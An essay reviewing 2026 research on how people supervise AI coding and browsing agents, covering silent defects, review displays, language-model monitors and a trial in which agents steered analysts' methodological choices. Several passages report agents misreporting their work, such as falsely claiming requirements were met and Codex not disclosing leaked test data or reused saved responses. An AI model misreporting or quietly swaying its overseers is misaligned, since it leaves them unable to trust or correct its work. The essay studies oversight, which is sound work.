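A software agent that works for an hour can make hundreds of small choices before anyone looks at the result. Its supervisor may know it handles dates poorly, but still has to find where it used them. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices, each with a 99 percent chance of being acceptable. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 are acceptable is only 13 percent, and an average of two will be unacceptable. Checking each choice for a minute would take more than three hours, so many supervisors wait for the agent to finish and then review its work.

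In the formal models of takeover, the supervisor sees every state and can act before the agent does. A reviewer acts after the agent, by rejecting its work, correcting it or sending the agent back to try again. Acting late does less harm in coding than in driving, because a programmer can undo most mistakes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But later choices build on earlier ones, so correcting the 20th of 200 may mean redoing the next 180. Failures are also harder to see than a car drifting out of its lane. For example, a billing program that ignores refunds still runs smoothly.

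### Configuring, planning, monitoring and reviewing

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers described work at four stages.

| Stage | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring | Wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete | Agents sometimes ignored instructions |
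| Planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log and noticed unusually long runs | An agent that had gone off track was hard to redirect |
| Reviewing | Read the changes, ran tests, or asked another model to judge them | Code they hadn't written was slow to understand |

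Configuring an agent and planning its task leave it fewer choices to make alone, even though both happen before there is anything to override. One developer, for example, sometimes wrote the most important piece of code and put it in the plan.

Developers rarely monitored agents while they worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small enough to review afterwards. Stepping in partway through also achieved little. One developer found that giving an agent the right information mid-task didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The later a developer restarts a run, the more work is lost.

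Developers talked about reviewing more than any other stage, and they used shortcuts to do it. They skimmed, and they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also trusted agents most in areas they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and was more confident if the answers matched, though a match is weak evidence of correctness if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

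These shortcuts save time, and some are sensible for a prototype that nobody will depend on. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. They took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. People who now leave agents running for hours may monitor them differently.

### Silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch errors that nothing draws attention to. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which edited the file directly. Each participant got two correct solutions, two with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a "silent defect", an error the checks missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants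 could read the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent before handing in the work.

To plant a silent defect, the researchers had the agent break a requirement that the checks didn't cover.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught and fixed | Average confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
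| Report each machine's status | Used the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used the request listed first, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again at the end | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, but participants' confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they submitted faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

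Few participants simply accepted the code, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the 43 unsuccessful reviews went wrong.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
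| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In the billing task, a participant could run the supplied example repeatedly without learning whether the code handled refunds correctly. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error at once, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to ask what the agent might have got wrong, and a reviewer who just asks the agent to "check the code" leaves that question to the agent.

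Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviews work better, since repairing a defect also takes time. Participants also rated themselves as more thorough when they had caught the defect, but they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may make a review feel thorough.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They interpreted their checks better in the second half but didn't check more often. Learning about a missed error may have caused the improvement, but so could practice, and one participant said the performance results made them suspect a trap. Four of the six tasks contained an error, so participants had far more reason for suspicion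 than someone whose agent is usually right.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, participants caught 40 percent of silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round and 39 percent of those that preceded one. This comparison is hard to interpret because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

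### Do more interruptions mean better oversight?

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it nearly twice as often as beginners, and Anthropic suggests that they may have better instincts for when to step in. Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7 percent), wanted to do the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed what they wanted (5 percent). Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups.

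An interruption rate combines needed and needless interventions. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns. One supervisor interrupts eight of those turns and one good turn, while another interrupts one bad turn and eight good ones. Both interrupt 9 percent of turns, so Anthropic would need to know which turns were going wrong to tell the supervisors apart.

The interruption rate also depends on things other than the supervisor's judgement. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten. A better agent also needs fewer corrections. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

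In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who used agents more often were no better at catching silent defects. Programming skill seemed to matter more. Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who caught a defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. A company that judged its supervisors by how often they clicked or typed could therefore reward the wrong ones.

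Agents also pause their own work to ask users questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this over twice as often in the hardest tasks as in the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason, accounting for 35 percent of these pauses, is to offer a choice between approaches. The user then doesn't have to spot the choice, but this depends on the agent recognising it.

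### Displays for reviewing an agent's work

Better displays might help reviewers find errors in a long record of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants used the ordinary display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Participants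 complained that the record was long and repetitive, and several checked the details only if the final answer looked odd.

The second study compared shorter displays. People recognised the fewest wrong answers, 39 percent, when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. They often accepted an answer because the steps looked reasonable, although an agent can still make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan. They recognised the most, 65 percent, when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but this display took them the longest to use. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

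For the final experiment, the researchers linked that list to the full record, so clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. The counts below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Old display | New display |
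|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. They made two fewer needless rejections and took less time, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Their increased confidence is more worrying, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it again.

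The green ticks beside each requirement may have caused some of this. The ticks relied on the agent's own account, so they appeared even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants could check the listed facts, but one pointed out that they couldn't check whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

### When both options are defensible

A reviewer might want to change some of the agent's choices in the aquarium task even though they weren't mistakes. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed the estimated child's price each wanted it calculated differently, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices.

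Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied such choices in a randomised trial published on 27 October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farmers and recommend whether to expand it. They made four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. One was whether to measure crops per hectare or per unit of input, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

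For each decision, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it. If the agents had no influence, analysts would have agreed with them about half the time, whatever the analysts' own preferences. They agreed 86 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 81 percent for which farms to include to 92 percent for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

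One way to interpret the 86 percent is to suppose that analysts simply followed the agent in some share *f* of decisions and ignored it in the rest. They would then agree with it at a rate of

f + (1 − f) / 2

which equals 86 percent if *f* is 72 percent. Under that assumption, the coin flip settled nearly three quarters of the decisions.

Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection from the agent's influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed it 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6 percent of the time when it agreed with them. When they explained their decisions later, 77 percent reused the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15 percent mentioned their source. Fifty-two percent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these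 analysts about as much as the others.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts recommended expansion 54 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the trial's main analysis (one-sided p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had numbers to compare with a target, so the agent had less room to persuade them, but it had already influenced how they calculated those numbers.

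It is hard to say how many of these analysts should have overridden the agent, because the four-cell table of good, needless and missed interventions applies only when one option produces a better result, and here neither did. TecnoAndroid reasonably points out that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. It also describes experiments in which wrong AI suggestions clearly did harm, cutting people's accuracy to about a third of its level without AI while nearly doubling their confidence.

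For a judgement call, it makes more sense to ask whether the supervisor knew there was a choice and considered what the client needed. Crops per hectare is a natural measure for farmers who are short of land, and crops per unit of input for farmers who are short of money. An analyst who knew which shortage applied had a good reason to overrule the agent, but the answer was left to chance if the analyst never thought about it.

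Outside the experiment, agents' preferences wouldn't be assigned at random. If 100 analysts were evenly divided and all used agents with the same preference, about 86 might choose the same option, and their agreement would look like independent support for it. But the trial covered only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes, and the researchers had strengthened the agents' preferences, so ordinary agents may have less influence. Analysts without an agent took longer (a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65), and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Those 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced, so the differences may not be due to the agents.

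### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents, including the loss of skill through lack of practice. They also describe approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests.

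AI agents add a feedback loop that was absent from the industrial plants Bainbridge described, because developers train language models partly on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, even if nobody intends it to. Those summaries then make the next review even shallower.

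The short-term parts of this argument have good support. Developers skim, and participants confidently handed in faulty code. The evidence for lasting damage is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. None of the agent studies described here followed the same supervisors for months. Frequent users of agents were neither better nor detectably worse at finding silent defects, and participants improved within one session after seeing what they had missed. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed agent.

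Their proposed remedies would be worth testing even if the damage turns out to be small:

- Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's.
- Agents could present a finished batch of related changes for review, instead of asking about every action.
- Organisations could plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether supervisors catch them.
- Supervisors could regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.
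- The person who approves the work could be someone who doesn't benefit from its approval.

Supervisors improved in the second round of the silent-defect experiment, which suggests that planting errors may help, provided supervisors learn what they missed. Asking supervisors to record their own view first looks less promising, at least for judgement calls, because analysts who had done something similar still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that tracking supervisors' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

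They argue that better tools won't necessarily solve the problem, because tools help only if people have the attention and knowledge to use them. The display experiment supports this argument, since people given clearer information were no better at finding errors. But it tested only one design, whose ticks repeated the agent's own mistakes.

### Monitors that point to choices and evidence

A different kind of tool would find the few choices that need a person's attention and show what the agent did. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested language models as such monitors in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* Their example is an agent that leaves incomplete records out of an analysis. This may be reasonable, but the user should know about it because it changes which people the conclusion applies to.

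They built three tests from software projects, with 100 examples each. In the first, they deleted requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the instructions no longer covered. In the second, they changed the code so that it broke its documentation but still passed the existing tests, much like the silent defects above. The third used records of real coding sessions, cut off just before a user objected to a choice, and the monitor had to identify that choice.

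Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that organises the evidence before the monitor reads it. For a coding session, it groups each request with the agent's actions and reply, sorts these groups by task, and keeps a link to the original record. The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so its output can't include a made-up justification for what the agent did. The table gives average scores for eight models, where 1 is perfect.

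| What the monitor had to do | Original records | Organised evidence | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name behaviour that the instructions left open | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Locate code that departs from its documentation | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Explain how that code's behaviour changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Find evidence of the choice a user objected to | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Organising the evidence helped monitors find the right code much more than it helped them understand it. In the last row, a monitor succeeded if it cited any of the evidence that reviewers had marked, and even the best monitor cited none of it in 39 percent of sessions. Monitors also did worse on long sessions, where supervisors need them most. Across three of the models, the average score on that test fell from 0.67 for the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 for the longest third. Organising the evidence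 raised the score for the longest third to 0.53.

The test based on users' objections misses choices that users didn't notice. The altered code partly makes up for this, because the researchers knew about every change they had made.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful if it doesn't raise too many false alarms. In the earlier example, an agent makes 200 choices, two of them bad. Suppose a monitor flags 60 percent of bad choices and 5 percent of good ones (these rates are invented). On average, it flags 1.2 bad choices and about ten good ones. The supervisor then examines about 11 choices instead of 200, but will miss an average of at least 0.8 bad ones per task by relying on the flags alone. If the monitor flagged 30 percent of good choices, the supervisor would have about 60 to examine and might go back to skimming.

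Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the agent's score had improved because test data had leaked into its training data. In another, its checks of an online service had passed only because it reused saved responses instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed neither problem when it worked alone, but with the added review it disclosed both, along with the problems in the other three tasks. Five chosen examples are not enough to establish how often the added review would work.

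None of these tests measured whether people make better decisions with the monitor's help. The monitor has an advantage over the display with green ticks because it draws on code and recorded actions as well as the agent's account of them. But a language model still decides what to flag and how to describe it. In one of the Codex tasks, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases that a system finds) mattered more, so the agent asked the user, who chose accuracy. Anthropic's trial suggests that if the question had included an argument for one measure, most users would have chosen that measure.
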